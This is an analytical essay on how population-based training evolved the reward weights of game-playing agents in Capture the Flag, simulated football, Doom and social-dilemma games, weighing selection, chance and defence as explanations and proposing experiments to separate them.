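In a survey, participants rated the FTW agents as more collaborative than the human players. The agents had evolved under a ranking, with built-in rewards for tagging, yet people apparently did not find them unpleasant as teammates. But the survey measured impressions, and a teammate who captures a lot of flags may seem collaborative simply because the team wins.

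In a separate study of the agents' weaknesses, two professional games testers, who could talk freely, played as a team against a fixed pair of FTW agents on a complicated map that the agents had not seen in training. After six hours, the testers won consistently by studying and mapping the agents' usual routes and coordinating their own runs to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, also reported both tests.

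If a draw counts as half a win, the testers' record on random maps puts them about 81 rating points behind the agents per player. That is only slightly more than the gap at which a weaker agent in the population would copy a stronger one. The agents' defeats on the fixed map came against testers who had studied them, a kind of opponent their training never included. Agents in the population learned and copied one another throughout training, but the pair that faced the testers did neither while playing them.

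The agents had physical advantages over humans. They hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans, and tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans. Humans were better at long range because they saw a sharper image and could aim more finely. About 17% of humans' successful tags came from more than five map units away, compared with 0.5% of the agents'.

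To see how much accuracy mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues discarded some of the agents' tags at random. Against scripted bots of medium skill, the agents won every game at their normal accuracy and 90% of games when their accuracy was reduced to 40%, which is below human accuracy. Slowing the agents' tagging didn't change their results until their average time to a successful tag passed 375 milliseconds. At 448 milliseconds, they still won 85% of games.

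These agents had learned to play with fast reactions before their reactions were slowed. For the 2019 post, Jaderberg and colleagues trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds (four steps) late from the start. Strong human players won 21% of their games against the new agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The professional testers won 30%, not much more than against the original agents. The new agents made about as many tags as people did, but they picked up, captured and recovered more flags.

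## How the Capture the Flag agents' reward weights changed

Jaderberg and colleagues published curves for three of the 13 reward weights. The agent's weight for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for the opponents capturing a flag both doubled.

By the end of training, stopping opponents had more weight in the agent's internal reward, relative to picking up flags, than at the start. Selection on relative fitness could cause this shift by favouring harm to rivals. The shift could also have occurred because defence helps agents win, because agents need a reward for picking up flags early in training, or by chance.

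### Three weights out of thirteen

Neither the 2018 preprint nor the 2019 post has curves for the other ten weights. The preprint plots the average and spread across the population for three other settings, including the learning rate. For the reward weights, it refers only to "the agent", so it is unclear how much the weights varied among the 30 agents. In the post, Jaderberg and colleagues also describe agents that saw the game with a delay or played the full version of Quake III Arena, but give no reward weights for them.

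It is also unclear which of the two tagging rewards doubled. A larger reward for tagging flag carriers would suggest defence, while a larger reward for tagging anyone else would be closer to rewarding harm in general.

The curves show relative magnitudes, but the preprint doesn't define what they are relative to. This matters because a fall in one weight can raise the relative size of the others. Suppose the three plotted weights are 4 for a pick-up, 1 for a tag and 1 for an opponents' capture, and the researchers divided each by the total. The tag and the capture penalty then each have a share of 1/6. If the pick-up weight falls to 1 and the other two weights stay the same, their shares double to 1/3 each.

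If the researchers divided by the total of all 13 weights, the pick-up weight would have to start at more than half of that total to produce the same effect, which is less likely. Either way, the agent's incentives changed, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't alter which behaviour earns the most reward. But the fall in the pick-up weight may be the only change to explain, rather than one of three.

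### How the agents' behaviour changed

To track the agents' behaviour, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 1,000 games for each agent they analysed, in which two copies of the agent played two scripted bots of medium skill. They cut the games into two-second clips and described every moment by 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent was in its own base and whether it could see its teammate. A program then sorted similar clips into 32 groups, and the researchers counted how often each kind of behaviour occurred at different stages of training.

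Agents learned early to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end, which the researchers linked to the larger penalty for a capture by the opponents.

The scripted bots did not improve during training, so the late rise in defence reflects a change in the agents' own policies and not just a response to harder test games. The penalty may not have caused that change, because the agents had also been learning against increasingly strong opponents, which could have taught them to defend even if their reward weights had stayed the same.

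The other two behaviours are only loosely connected to the published weights. None of the three weights rewards following a teammate. In the 2019 post, Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that agents stopped doing this as they learned to cooperate in more complementary ways. Ordinary learning could produce that shift without any change in rewards. Only agents with the slow part of the network waited in the opponents' base. A large reward for pick-ups seems likely to encourage this, but agents without the slow part also had evolved rewards, so the rewards alone were not enough.

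### Harm to rivals or ordinary defence?

Because Capture the Flag is a zero-sum game, one would expect a reward for tagging and a penalty for opponents' captures whether selection favoured winning or harming rivals.

When the score is tied, an opponents' capture hurts a team's chances of winning about as much as its own capture helps them. Under the default Quake points, though, an agent loses nothing when the opponents capture its flag. It can even gain points by letting an opponent take the flag, because it gets 2 points for tagging the carrier and 1 for returning the flag, and loses none if the carrier escapes and scores. A penalty for opponents' captures gives the agent a reason to avoid that risk.

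Defence also becomes more valuable as opponents improve. Suppose an agent learns a skill that stops a quarter of the opponents' captures. Against beginners who capture one flag every five games, the skill saves one flag every 20 games. Against experts who capture eight flags a game, it saves two flags every game. The penalty could have grown late in training because opponents were by then capturing enough flags to make defence worthwhile.

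Selection on an absolute score could also favour defence. If fitness were the number of flags an agent's team captured, the team would still need its own flag at its base to score. The incentive to defend would be weaker than if selection used match results, because a capture by the opponents would hurt the team only by keeping its flag away from its base.

Telling harm from defence would require identifying tags that hurt opponents without helping the agent's team to win, and the published results don't separate these from useful tags. The agents with delayed vision tagged opponents about as often as people did, so there is no sign that they tagged excessively, though the delay may have made tagging harder. Selection for harm could therefore explain the rise in the defensive weights, but the rise could also have happened without it.

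### Learning the basics first

A reward for picking up flags is most useful to an agent that rarely gets them back to its base. Suppose a beginner picks up the opponents' flag once in ten games and captures it once in every 50 pick-ups. In 500 games, it gets 50 rewards for pick-ups and one for a capture, so it learns almost everything from the pick-ups. A skilled agent that picks up 20 flags a game and captures 15 gets plenty of feedback from captures alone.

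Once agents have learned to reach the flag, a large reward for picking it up can distract them from winning, much as a footballer rewarded for touching the ball learned to dribble in circles. Selection for winning should therefore reduce the weight of the pick-up reward at that stage.

The order in which the agents learned about the game supports this. Jaderberg and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could read 200 yes-or-no facts about the game, such as whether the agent had the flag, from the network's internal activity. Facts about the agent's own base became readable first, followed by facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later by facts about tagging and the teammate's situation.

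*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar progression in simulated football, where agents trained with PBT moved from random play to chasing the ball and eventually to signs of cooperation. This result concerns behaviour and doesn't show that rewards must change in the same order.

Agents trained without opponents provide more direct evidence about changing rewards. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) trained agents on two grid puzzles in which an agent finds a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. Besides the reward for solving the puzzle, agents could get small rewards for causing any change in their own state, for visiting unfamiliar states and for being close to the goal. An evolutionary search chose how the weights on these three rewards changed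 during training, scoring each schedule only by how well the trained agent solved the puzzle.

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba tried four search methods on each puzzle. In all eight cases, the reward for unfamiliar states had the largest weight at the start. Selection favoured this weighting even though the puzzles had no opponents to harm, much as it may have favoured flag pick-ups among the Capture the Flag agents.

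The schedules were less consistent later in training. In one puzzle, the best schedule shifted weight towards closeness to the goal, while the other three still gave most weight to unfamiliar states at the end. In the other puzzle, two schedules shifted and two did not. The search for that puzzle never improved on its initial random candidates, so evolution contributed little to those schedules. The study supports a large exploratory reward early in training more strongly than it supports a general rule that such rewards fall later.

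### Chance

A weight can also change because a successful network happens to carry it, or through mutation. A given weight rises in about one copy in forty and falls in about as many. Four rises of 20% are enough to double it, since 1.2⁴ = 2.07.

Suppose a weight has no effect on play, and follow it down a line of descent. The chance that it ends at about double its original value or more depends on how many times the line has passed through a copy:

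| Copies in the line of descent | Chance that a given weight doubles | Chance that at least two of 13 double |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 4% | about 10% |
| 450 (the maximum) | about 12% | nearly half |

The last column matters because the researchers chose which three weights to plot. If they picked the ones that had changed most, two doublings are less surprising than they look. The figures assume that none of the 13 weights affects winning. That can't be true of the weight on captures, so the figures only show how much the weights could move by chance alone.

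Chance may also have set the starting point. If the program drew each of an agent's starting weights separately, about ten of the 30 agents would have begun with a pick-up weight more than twice the median of 1. One of them may have taken an early lead for reasons unrelated to that weight and passed on its whole table of weights. Later, an agent's weight can double or halve in a single step without mutation when the agent copies a network from another line.

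One run is a poor guide to how useful evolved rewards are. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba searched for schedules using a single random starting point, then used the best schedules to train new agents from ten starting points. In one puzzle, new agents trained with the schedules from two search methods failed completely in seven of ten runs. Their average score was 0.27, compared with 0.87 for agents rewarded only for solving the puzzle.

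Some of the data for a better test may already exist. Jaderberg and colleagues trained the full agent and a version without the slow part of the network, each separately on indoor and outdoor maps, which produced four populations with evolved rewards. If the pick-up weight fell and the defensive weights rose in all four, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Testing this would only require the researchers to publish the weights they recorded.

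### What the agents could not evolve

The researchers fixed the sign of each weight, and mutations only multiplied the weights, so no reward could become a penalty, or the reverse. Selection could nearly remove a reward, since 11 downward mutations reduce its weight to less than a tenth of its original value, but it couldn't, for example, produce an agent that was penalized for tagging.

The fixed signs also kept the weight for a teammate's capture positive, so agents could not evolve a penalty for it. Such a penalty would have been the clearest possible evidence of hostility towards rivals, because teammates compete to be copied and the penalty would be hard to explain as ordinary good play. Selection for winning would probably have opposed it anyway, because teammates share the result of the match.

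Agents could get rewards only for the 13 game events, so they could not be rewarded for a fall in an opponent's rating, or rewarded more for a tag that saved a flag than for a pointless one. The population could evolve larger rewards for particular events that usually hurt opponents, but not a general reward for opponents' losses.

Jaderberg and colleagues also didn't test how rewards evolve when agents are selected on an absolute score, such as flags captured. They trained some agents directly on fetch, but with fixed rewards, so we can't tell from those agents which rewards would have evolved if fitness had been measured by flags collected.

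Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge that they found it difficult to maintain variety among the agents, which makes it easier for one agent's weights to spread through the population by chance. They also describe PBT as greedy, so a large early reward for pick-ups may have spread because it improved play quickly, whether or not it was the best preparation for later learning.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

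The most useful new experiment would keep the game the same and change the measure of fitness. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) did this on a small scale with the video game Pong in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*. Each reward rule assigned 0 or 1 to each of three ball positions (behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, or behind the agent's own), so there were eight possible rules. After every million steps of training, the program removed the worst rule for each of three goals and introduced new ones.

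| Goal used for selection | Reward behind opponent's paddle | Reward between paddles | Reward behind own paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score points | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lose points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the rally going | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Selecting for different goals therefore produced different rewards in the same game. The rule selected for losing gave no reward, because an agent that learns nothing already loses nearly every point. A rule that rewarded losing directly did about equally well, and the program broke ties at random, so the surviving rule alone reveals little about the goal behind it. But Pong doesn't test whether ranking favours harm, because the agents played the game's built-in opponent rather than one another, and the rules contained no penalties.

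A Capture the Flag experiment could use four kinds of population. Fitness would be either match results or the number of flags captured, measured either in games between members of the population or in separate games against fixed outside opponents. In all four, agents would still learn by playing one another, so their training opponents would improve. The fixed opponents would have to be strong, such as saved copies of earlier agents, because the trained agents already beat medium-skill bots every time.

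The explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Ranking favours harm to rivals | The tagging reward and capture penalty end higher when the program measures fitness against members of the population |
| Defence helps to win | They end higher when fitness is match results than when it is flags captured |
| Beginners need to learn the basics | The pick-up weight is high early and falls later in all four versions |
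| Weights spread by chance | Weights differ as much between repeats of one version as between versions |

The effect of ranking would be easiest to see with flags captured as the fitness measure, because then the total can shrink and costly harm is possible. Suppose a team gives up c captures to prevent b captures by its opponents, and each player's score is the team's total. In a population of N agents, the player and its teammate each lose c, and two rivals each lose b. The player's standing against the average of the others changes by:

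(c + 2b)/(N − 1) − c

The act improves its standing only if b is greater than (N − 2)c/2. With 30 agents, a team would have to prevent more than 14 captures for each one it gave up, which is hardly possible. With four agents, it would have to prevent more than one. The experimenters should therefore include some very small populations, or they might find no effect only because 30 agents are too many.

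Mutations should also be able to change a weight's sign. If they added or subtracted a small random amount, a reward of 0.1 could become a penalty of 0.1. A dummy weight that isn't connected to any event would help. Any change in it must come from chance or from the network that carries it, which gives a baseline for judging the other weights.

Each version needs several runs. If a weight is equally likely to rise or fall by chance, it will rise in all five runs only about 3% of the time. Five runs of four versions would require 20 populations and, at the original scale, nearly 70 million games, so it might be better to start with a simpler game that has the same structure.

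The experimenters could then test the evolved weights by training new agents, giving some untrained networks the weights from early in a run and others the final weights, and doing the same with copies of one skilled network. If pick-ups matter mainly to beginners, the early weights should work better for the untrained networks and the final weights for the skilled ones. If the weights changed only by chance, neither set should have a consistent advantage.

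## Evolved rewards in other competitive games

Jaderberg and colleagues published curves for only three reward weights from one game, so chance could explain part of what they found. Chance would be a less likely explanation if similar changes appeared in other games. The closest comparison is a 2019 experiment by Liu and colleagues, who evolved the rewards of simulated footballers through selection on match results and plotted how the weights changed.

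### Four rewards, each with its own horizon

The footballers play two against two. Each has a spherical body with two fixed arms and kicks the ball by spinning fast enough to hit it with an arm. Twenty times a second, it chooses how to accelerate, turn and jump. A match ends with the first goal or after 45 seconds.

The researchers switched off collisions between players, which made fouls impossible. A player could hurt the other team only by winning the ball, keeping it or scoring.

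An agent's internal reward has four parts, which Liu and colleagues call channels:

| Channel | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Goal | A reward when its team scores |
| Concede | A penalty when the opponents score |
| Speed to ball | A reward at each step for moving towards the ball |
| Ball speed to goal | A reward at each step for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal |

The two speed rewards are dense, meaning an agent can receive them at almost every step. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 and an agent runs towards the ball at 2 metres per second for a full match. Over the match's 900 actions, it receives 1,800 for running, so with equal weights the goal would make almost no difference to what it learns.

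PBT adjusts a weight α for each channel to correct such imbalances. It also adjusts a separate discount factor γ for each channel, which Liu and colleagues introduced in this experiment. The agent maximises the expected value of:

Σⱼ αⱼ Σₜ γⱼᵗ rⱼ,ₜ

Here rⱼ,ₜ is the reward from channel j at step t. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one second ahead counts for 12% of its value. With 0.999, a reward ten seconds ahead still counts for 82%. Separate discount factors therefore let an agent use a long horizon for goals and a short one for speed towards the ball, which a single factor would not allow.

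### A low threshold for copying

The program picks all four players in a match uniformly at random from a population of 32 agents, whereas agents in Capture the Flag mostly met opponents of similar skill. An agent's fitness is its Elo rating, and a team's rating is the average of its two players' ratings.

When an agent is due for a comparison, the program draws one rival at random. The agent copies the rival if its expected win rate against that rival is below 47%. Under the Elo formula, the rival needs a lead of only about 21 points, which gives it a 53% chance of winning. The Capture the Flag rule appears to require 70%. If ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 37 points, one round of copying raises the average by about 19 points. A binary tournament would raise it by 21, so the threshold reduces the gain only slightly.

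Such a low threshold would normally let luck decide many comparisons. Liu and colleagues counter this by updating the ratings slowly. A win over an equally rated team adds only 0.05 points, so an agent needs more than 400 extra wins against such teams to gain 21 points.

An agent can first copy a rival after learning from 2 billion frames, and then once every 400 million frames. It takes the rival's whole network but only about half of the rival's settings, chosen at random. Each setting then has a 10% chance of changing by 20%. Because a reward weight is copied with the network only about half the time, it is less likely to spread through hitchhiking than in Capture the Flag.

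### From chasing the ball to winning the match

During training, the evolved rewards shifted from chasing the ball towards the result of the match, as the speed-to-ball weight fell quickly relative to the others. The penalty for conceding shrank towards zero early on and grew again near the end, so agents first learned mainly to score and later to defend as well.

The discount factors changed in the same direction. Agents came to weigh goals, conceded goals and the ball's speed towards goal over a longer horizon, while speed towards the ball soon counted only in the short term.

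The agents' behaviour followed a similar course. At first they ran at the ball faster and faster, and both teammates crowded around it. Later they spread out, and passes of more than 10 metres became as common as interceptions over the same distance. No channel rewards passing, so teamwork arose from individual rewards and the pressure to win.

Mutation is too slow to explain a large change early in training. In the first 10 billion frames, an agent gets about 20 chances to copy, so a given weight mutates about twice at most. Any large early fall in a weight must come mainly from agents that started with lower values displacing the others, which could reflect either selection on the weight itself or hitchhiking.

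Liu and colleagues repeated one experiment three times from different random starting points to see which settings mattered. They reasoned that a setting with little effect on play would change less consistently across runs. They report consistent changes in the entropy cost and in the learning rate of the network that estimates future reward, but don't comment on the reward weights.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the benefit of evolving rewards. PBT improved agents that had only the goal and concede channels, and adding the two speed channels made early learning much easier. But no version used all four channels with fixed weights, so the dense rewards might have helped almost as much if their weights had never changed.

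Agents can learn teamwork in this game without evolved rewards. Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2021), in *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch*, trained players for a version of the same two-against-two game without jumping, using a fixed, hand-written reward. Their agents practised alone, then played against an agent from the solo stage, and finally played in pairs against two agents from the one-against-one stage.

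Samtani and colleagues report dribbling, interceptions and coordinated play after fewer than 40 million interactions, whereas the PBT agents needed at least 40 billion. Their reward gave scoring and conceding equal weight at every stage. However, the staged opponents had some of the same effect as a changing reward, since an agent alone on the pitch has nobody to defend against.

### When strength depends on the opposition

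In Capture the Flag, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A was only a possibility. Liu and colleagues found evidence of one in football when they held a tournament of a million matches between ten teams from different training methods. Three of the teams formed a cycle:

- A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B.
- B won or drew 71.1% of its matches against C.
- C won or drew 65.3% of its matches against A.

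These figures count a draw as a success for both sides, so they don't prove the cycle by themselves. If more than 19.4% of the matches between A and B were draws, B won more of them than A did. Nash averaging, the method that picked out these three teams, provides better evidence. It finds a mix of teams that no single team can beat on average. If one of the three had generally beaten both the others, the mix would not have included all three.

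The teams' Elo ratings did not show the cycle. B had the highest rating in the tournament (1,084), C was second (1,069) and A was fifth (1,016). By the Elo formula, B should beat A about 60% of the time (Liu and colleagues give 62%), but it won 40.3%.

A simplified example shows how such a cycle affects selection. Suppose type A beats type B in 60% of matches, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 65%, with no draws. The table gives each type's average win rate when one type makes up 80% of the population and the other two make up 10% each.

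| Population | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly A | 50% | 44% | 60% |
| Mostly C | 39% | 65% | 50% |
| Mostly B | 57% | 51% | 36% |

When most agents are of type A, C wins most often and spreads. Once C is common, B does best, and once B is common, A does. Selection can keep replacing agents without producing better players. The reward weights that produced each type would become more or less common along with it.

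A reward for obstructing opponents could therefore spread because it counters a common style of play, then disappear when that style does. A snapshot of the population taken while the style was common would show a strong reward for harming opponents, even though selection favored it only temporarily.

The football agents showed signs of adapting to the opponents they trained against. Those with separate discount factors had the highest rating in a tournament between the best teams of five trained populations, but they did worse against the three fixed test teams than similar agents with a single discount factor. Liu and colleagues concluded that the training population was less varied than the test teams.

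### Rewards that selection failed to remove

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, a later paper by many of the same researchers, gave the footballers human-like bodies that can fall over. It appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in *Science Robotics* in 2022. The agents learned to move by imitating an hour and three-quarters of recorded human play, practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and then played two-against-two matches.

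PBT again evolved a weight and a discount factor for each reward, and how closely agents should imitate the drills. The basic rewards were the same four as before. The researchers independently trained three populations of 16 agents, each population for six weeks.

A team consisted of two copies of one agent, so teammates never competed to be copied. Fitness came from Nash averaging, which measures an agent against the mix of agents that no single agent can beat. In the cycle of A, B and C, all three would tie for first place, even if the population contained ten copies of A and one of B. This makes it harder for a style to spread just because the population contains many agents it beats. Fitness is still relative, since the mix depends on which agents are in the population.

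At each replacement, the agent with the lowest fitness copied another agent chosen at random. An agent therefore only had to avoid coming last, and gained nothing by rising from tenth place to first. This selection is much weaker than truncation selection. If fitness is normally distributed, one replacement raises the average of 16 agents by about 0.12 standard deviations.

The researchers compared populations with different rewards. With rewards only for scoring and conceding, agents moved slowly and couldn't get up after a fall. Adding the two speed rewards produced the best players. The researchers then added two teamwork rewards, one for kicking the ball towards a teammate and one for controlling a large share of the pitch. Agents with these added rewards generally played worse and sent the ball towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly.

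Selection could have fixed this by shrinking the two new weights until they had little effect, but it evidently didn't. The researchers suggest that 16 agents may be too few to tune so many settings. A reward can thus remain in a population even though agents would play better without it. If a reward for harming rivals persisted in a population this small, that alone would not show that selection favoured it.

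Dense rewards also remained important to the finished agents. In one recorded attack, the reward for moving towards the ball made up most of the agent's expected return, though the share from scoring rose before the shot. The speed-to-ball reward could still dominate after its weight fell, because a small reward at every step can add up to more than a large reward that rarely comes.

### Selecting on wins or on kills

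In *Sample Factory*, Petrenko, Huang and colleagues (2020) used a single computer to train populations of eight agents to play the video game Doom. The agents' rewards included points for killing opponents, damaging them and finding new weapons, and penalties for dying and switching weapons too often. PBT changed the individual reward weights, the learning rate and the entropy cost.

In one population, agents dueled each other, and fitness was the share of duels an agent won. Agents in other populations played against the game's scripted opponents and soon won every match, so Petrenko and colleagues selected them by total kills.

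This comes close to an experiment on how the fitness measure shapes rewards, because kills against scripted opponents are an absolute score and wins in duels within the population are a relative one. However, the opponents changed along with the fitness measure, and Petrenko and colleagues don't report how the reward weights changed in either case.

The best agents from the two populations played each other in 100 duels. The agent from the population that trained on itself won 78, lost three and drew 19. The researchers concluded that the other agent had become too specialised in beating the scripted opponents. Both agents had evolved rewards, so the result provides little evidence about what evolving them contributed.

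The copying rule is also uncertain. In the main text, an agent copies the best agent if its own win rate is less than half the best agent's. In the appendix, agents in the worst 30% copy from the best 30%, but in duels they do so only if the gap in win rate is at least 35 percentage points. If the best agent wins 60% of its duels, an agent that wins 27% would copy it under the main text's rule but not under the appendix's.

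Every 5 million frames, the program also altered the settings of the bottom 70% of agents, whether or not they had copied another agent. Each setting had a 15% chance of rising or falling by a factor of 1.2. If an agent spent the whole 2.5-billion-frame run in the bottom 70%, each of its weights would change about 75 times in 500 rounds. Chance alone would typically move a weight up or down by a factor of about five, so a final weight from a single run would be weak evidence of selection.

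DeepMind's XLand agents (2021) also trained with PBT, but their reward weights did not evolve. The agents played many different computer-generated 3D games, and each game's goal determined the reward. PBT adjusted other settings, including those that controlled which games an agent trained on.

The program measured fitness by comparing percentiles of the agents' scores, which were normalised to put different games on a common scale. An agent that scores 1.0 in seven games and zero in three has a higher average than one that scores 0.5 in all ten, but its 20th percentile is zero and the other's is 0.5. Selection on low percentiles therefore favours agents that rarely fail completely over agents that excel at some games and can't play others.

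### Rewards written by language models

In all these experiments, PBT could only adjust the rewards that the designers supplied. A language model could write new ones, including an unplanned reward for rivals' losses. In Eureka and Text2Reward, two systems from 2024, language models write reward functions as computer programs. It is unclear whether anyone has selected such programs by win rate among competing agents.

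In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested fixed rewards in the board game Connect Four. Their results suggest how well such selection might work. In one experiment, a language model supplied rewards by scoring individual moves. The researchers checked 9,954 of these scores by working out what could happen next in the game. About 80% pointed in the right direction, but the model gave positive scores to 556 of 3,444 avoidable blunders.

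Agents that learned from both these rewards and the result won 133 of 200 games, as many as agents that learned from the result alone. However, the rewards had limited influence because in the first training runs the program found a stored score for only about a third of the moves it looked up.

In a separate experiment, Luan and colleagues used a reward that followed hand-written rules. They trained agents with the reward, with its sign reversed, and without it. All the agents also received the normal reward for the game's result. The table gives wins out of 60.

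| Training run | Result only | Reward added | Reversed reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 1 |
| 3 | 38 | 27 | 3 |
| Win rate | 57.2% | 46.7% | 2.8% |

Selection by win rate would remove the reversed reward almost at once. It would be less reliable at removing the original reward, which seemed sensible but appears to have made the agents slightly worse. If the true win rates are 57% without the original reward and 47% with it, a comparison based on 60 games per agent would rank them in the wrong order about one time in eight.

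Differences between training runs would add to the errors. When Luan and colleagues added the language model's rewards to a different type of player, the effect in seven later runs ranged from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 17. A program that tested each new reward in only one run would often keep bad rewards and discard good ones.

### Changes that recur

| Game | Population | What evolved | Fitness | What happened to the rewards |
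|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | 30 | 13 reward weights | Predicted match results | Flag pick-ups fell; tagging and the penalty for opponents' captures rose |
| Football with simple bodies | 32 | Weights and discount factors of four rewards | Elo rating | Speed to ball fell; the penalty for conceding fell, then rose |
| Humanoid football | 16 | Weights and discount factors, and imitation of drills | Nash averaging | Moving towards the ball still made up most of the expected reward in one attack |
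| Doom duels | 8 | Reward weights | Share of duels won | Not reported |
| XLand | Not comparable | Other settings only | Score percentiles | Rewards did not evolve |

In both Capture the Flag and the first football experiment, the reward for a basic skill, such as reaching the flag or the ball, lost importance as agents improved, and the penalty for letting opponents score grew late in training. Because the games and learning algorithms differ, these shared changes are less likely to be due to chance. But the evidence comes from very few populations, and researchers at DeepMind ran both experiments.

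The early fall in the football penalty is hard to explain if ranking favours harm to rivals as such. A match ends with the first goal, so preventing the opponents' goal matters as much as scoring, and a general preference for opponents' failure should have been useful from the beginning. A more likely explanation is that beginners, who can hardly control the ball, learn more from trying to score than from goals they don't know how to prevent.

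### Rewards for a rival's loss

None of these experiments was designed to test a reward for rivals' losses beyond what winning requires. In the first football game, the penalty for conceding depends on the result itself, and players can't touch one another. Humanoid players can collide, and their game has no fouls. An agent could therefore gain by knocking an opponent over, but no reward depends on whether an opponent falls.

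The reward for controlling the pitch comes closer, because any space one team gains is space the other loses. But it was meant to encourage teammates to spread out, and controlling space is a normal part of football.

In Doom, damage doesn't count towards the score unless it leads to a kill, so an agent rewarded for damage could keep wounding opponents without winning more often. In a duel, however, wounding an opponent is usually a step towards killing it, and the reward could spread through the population for that reason alone.

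The way Petrenko and colleagues counted draws may also favor harming rivals. An agent's fitness rose by 1 for a win and by nothing for a draw or a loss, so an agent that turned a defeat into a draw gained nothing itself but took a win away from its rival. Suppose a cautious style turns 10% of an agent's duels from defeats into draws, and another 1% from wins into draws. The agent's own win rate falls by 1 percentage point, while its seven rivals lose 10 points in total, or about 1.4 each. Its standing therefore improves even though its absolute score falls.

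The penalty for dying could teach such caution, and selection could increase it without any reward for harm itself. This is possible only because neither player gets a win in a draw, so the total score is no longer fixed.

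## Evolved rewards in games where agents can gain or lose together

In Doom duels, winning differs only slightly from harming the rival, because a duel can end in a draw. The two differ much more in social dilemmas, where one player can lower everyone's score, including its own. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019, preprint 2018), Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind evolved rewards in two such games, using the same training framework as the Capture the Flag team.

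The aim was to evolve cooperation rather than harm, but players could also harm one another, at a small loss to themselves, by imposing fines.

### Cleanup and Harvest

In both games, five players move around a grid for 1,000 steps and get 1 point for each apple they collect. Each player sees only the area around itself.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while a separate aquifer is clean enough. Waste builds up in the aquifer, and players have to leave the field to clean it, which earns no points. No apples grow at the start, so no one can score until someone cleans the aquifer.

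In Harvest, apples regrow only where other apples remain nearby, so a patch that players pick clean never recovers. Each player gains by picking quickly, but the group collects more over the whole game if everyone leaves some apples behind.

Players can also tag each other. The tagger loses 1 point and the tagged player loses 50, so the group loses 51. Wang and colleagues included tagging so that players could punish free-riders, who eat the apples but leave the cleaning to others.

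### A reward that depends on other players

An agent's internal reward was its own points plus a social reward, u, which a small neural network calculated from the fortunes of all five players:

u = v₁ · max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ · max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Here f is a list of five numbers, one for each player, with the agent's own number first. Each w is a list of five weights, so the reward network has 14 adjustable numbers. PBT evolved these along with the learning rate and the entropy cost.

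In the retrospective version, each number in f is a running total of a player's recent points, which shrinks by 2.5% at every step. A player that collects an apple every ten steps has a total of about 4. A tag lowers that total to about −46, and it stays below zero for roughly 100 steps. In the prospective version, f instead holds each player's future points, as estimated by its own network.

Each inherited number in the reward network had a 10% chance of rising or falling by 0.1. A weight could therefore change sign in a single step, for example from 0.05 to −0.05, whereas the signs in Capture the Flag were fixed. An agent could evolve to get internal reward from other players' gains or from their losses.

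An agent's fitness depended only on apples and fines. After each game, the program kept 99.9% of the agent's old fitness and added 0.1% of its new score, so luck in a single game had little effect on it.

### Individual and group selection

The population had 50 agents. In the simplest arrangement, each agent had its own reward network, the program picked five agents at random for each game, and selection acted on each agent's own score.

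Suppose a player that cleans the aquifer gives up 20 apples, and its work produces 10 extra apples for each of the five players. A lone cleaner loses 10 apples overall, while the other four gain 10 each. If all five clean, each gains 5 × 10 − 20 = 30 apples. With random groups, an agent always does better by leaving the cleaning to others, so individual selection removes a reward that leads it to clean.

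Wang and colleagues tried two solutions to this problem. One matched cooperative agents with each other but still selected each agent on its own score. In the example, cleaners then play with cleaners and gain 30 apples each, while the others gain nothing.

The other was to give all five players in a game the same reward network, drawn from a separate population of reward networks. Policies were still selected on individual scores, but reward networks were selected on the total score of all five players. In the example, a reward network that trains everyone to clean adds 150 apples to the total.

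Reward networks still compete with one another under this arrangement, but rival networks are never in the same game. If players tag each other, they lower the fitness of the network they share without affecting the fitness of its rivals.

| Reward network | Groups | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 points | About 400 points |
| None | Cooperators together | Same as above | Same as above |
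| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Cooperators together | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by all five players | Random | Very high | Very high |

The scores are totals for the five players. In Harvest, a group scores 400 when everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The retrospective version of the shared networks did about as well as a hand-written reward from earlier research, which penalised agents for having more or less than others. The prospective version was less stable and generally did worse, probably because it helps only once agents can predict their scores well.

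Grouping cooperative agents together did not help when agents had no reward network. Agents that learn only from the apples they collect themselves all learn not to clean, so there are no cooperators to group.

Wang and colleagues did not separately test the three changes that distinguish the shared arrangement from the individual one: all players have the same reward, selection acts on the group's total, and reward networks are no longer copied along with policies. Testing a population with shared rewards but selection on individual scores would show whether the group total was essential. Their margins of error also describe differences between agents in a population, not between repeated runs.

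The measure of cooperation in Harvest is questionable too. An agent counts as cooperative if it scores below its group's average. Suppose all five players would have scored 80, but one tags another. The tagger then scores 79, the victim 30 and the other three 80 each, for an average of 69.8. By this measure, the victim is by far the most cooperative, and the tagger is slightly more cooperative than the three bystanders.

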